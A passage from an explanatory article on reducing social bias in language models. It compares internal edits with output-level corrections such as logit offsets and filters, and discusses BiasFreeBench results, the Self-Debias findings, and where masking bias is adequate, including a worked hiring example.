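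Finally, an internal edit may remove information that the model needs. Saravanan and colleagues give the example of a man going to a mosque, who is more likely to be Muslim than Christian. Sun and colleagues found that a model that represents race can avoid some stereotypes that a race-blind model reproduces. An output correction leaves this information available to the model, though a crude offset can still override it in the generated text.

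### What an output correction misses

An output correction covers only the words and situations its designer thought of. An offset on "he" and "she" does not correct "his", "father" or "John". A model may introduce an engineer as "a father of two" before the first pronoun, and the offset then makes the correct pronoun less likely. Self-Debias needs a description of each bias in words, and Xia's methods need a passage to remove. Neither has an obvious way to handle stereotypes triggered by a person's dialect.

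The correction is also separate from what the model has learned. A context-dependent offset exists only in the software that generates the text, so anyone who downloads the weights and runs them with other software gets the uncorrected model. A developer can build a fixed offset into the readout layer, but retraining that layer discards it, as it would a temperature.

A benchmark may miss remaining bias if it measures the same quantity that the correction adjusts. Suppose a developer computes a separate offset for each of 40 occupations, so that "he" and "she" are equally likely after "The nurse said that" and 39 similar prompts. A test that uses those prompts will show no bias, even if the model still gives every nurse in its stories a woman's name.

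### From probabilities to the answers people read

Xu and colleagues built BiasFreeBench to measure bias in written answers. It compares eight debiasing methods on seven models. One part uses BBQ questions that lack the information needed for an answer, such as whether a jogger or a wheelchair user is more productive. The Bias-Free Score is the share of answers in which the model goes against the stereotype or declines to choose.

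The table breaks down the score for Llama 3.1 8B. Self-Help has the model rewrite the prompt to remove bias before answering it.

| Method | Stereotyped | Anti-stereotyped | No choice | Bias-Free Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 27.8% | 24.6% | 52.4% |
| Fine-tuning on anti-stereotyped text | 47.9% | 39.4% | 12.8% | 52.1% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 41.4% | 21.3% | 37.3% | 58.6% |
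| Step-by-step reasoning | 17.2% | 12.6% | 70.3% | 82.8% |
| Self-Help | 4.5% | 2.4% | 93.2% | 95.5% |

Fine-tuning on anti-stereotyped text raises the probability of such text, yet the model gave stereotyped answers just as often as before. It only became less likely to answer that it couldn't tell. This is the closest the study comes to showing a gap between probabilities and answers, but Xu and colleagues did not compare the two on the same questions. The training sentences also came from StereoSet, so some of the failure may come from the change of task. The study did not test logit offsets.

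Every question lacks the information needed to answer it, so a model that never answers anything would score 100%. Self-Help's result therefore doesn't show whether the model would still answer when the text does say who is more productive.

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Debias*, found that correcting an answer after the fact can make a model's results worse. (Their method shares its name with the one from 2021 but works differently.) They asked four models to review their finished answers for bias and try again. Every model's average score over six fairness benchmarks and two reasoning tests fell, by 6.5 to 13.5 points. Qwen3-8B's average fell from 77.5 to 64.0, and its score on one fairness benchmark fell from 72.4 to 20.6. Feng and colleagues attribute this to refusals and incoherent rewriting.

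Asking Qwen3-8B to reconsider its answers on BBQ raised its score from 50% to 91% in BiasFreeBench but lowered it from 95% to 91% in Feng and colleagues' test. The scores measure different things, and the BiasFreeBench prompts pushed the model to pick a group by naming only the two groups as possible answers. Asking a model to reconsider may help if it has picked a group without evidence, but may also lead it to change a correct answer.

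Feng and colleagues also gave models the start of a stereotyped line of reasoning. In 12% to 33% of cases, the models wrote words such as "Wait" or "But", a sign that they were questioning it, but they usually still reached the stereotyped conclusion. Filtering the output did not solve the problem either. When the researchers added a filter called BiasFilter to a model they had already debiased, the model's score on an income-prediction benchmark fell from 67.1 to 54.5.

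Feng and colleagues' own solution was to train Qwen3-8B to interrupt and revise biased reasoning. After this training, it made 26 errors on 1,000 BBQ questions instead of 89, and its average score improved slightly when it was asked to reconsider. These results still concern only outputs, since they did not probe the hidden states. They also did not test logit offsets, so their findings give reason for caution about late corrections in general but are not direct evidence against offsets.

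### Which uses can tolerate masking

Masking can be good enough when one company runs the model, every user receives the corrected output, and the task is narrow enough to test thoroughly. One example is a translation service that must choose a pronoun for "the doctor". Its developers know where the choice arises, can offer both versions when the source text doesn't settle it, and can check the translations directly. A filter that makes a hosted chatbot less likely to produce slurs is similar. In both cases, the developers have to keep the correction in place through every update and repeat the tests when the model or its uses change.

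Masking is not good enough for a model whose weights other people will download, fine-tune or build into new products, because they may not apply the correction. It is also useless for systems that work directly with hidden states. For example, a program that matches résumés to jobs by comparing their vectors never computes word probabilities, so a logit offset cannot affect its decisions.

It also works poorly for decisions about people, even when the decision comes from the output. Suppose a model screens two equally good job applications, one in standard English and one in African American English. Its log-odds of "yes" against "no" are 1.0 for the first and 0.6 for the second, so it accepts both. If the developer finds the model too lenient and subtracts 0.8 from the logit of "yes", the values become 0.2 and −0.2, and the model accepts the first applicant but rejects the second. The model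 was already biased against the second application, but this didn't affect who was accepted until the developer adjusted the output.
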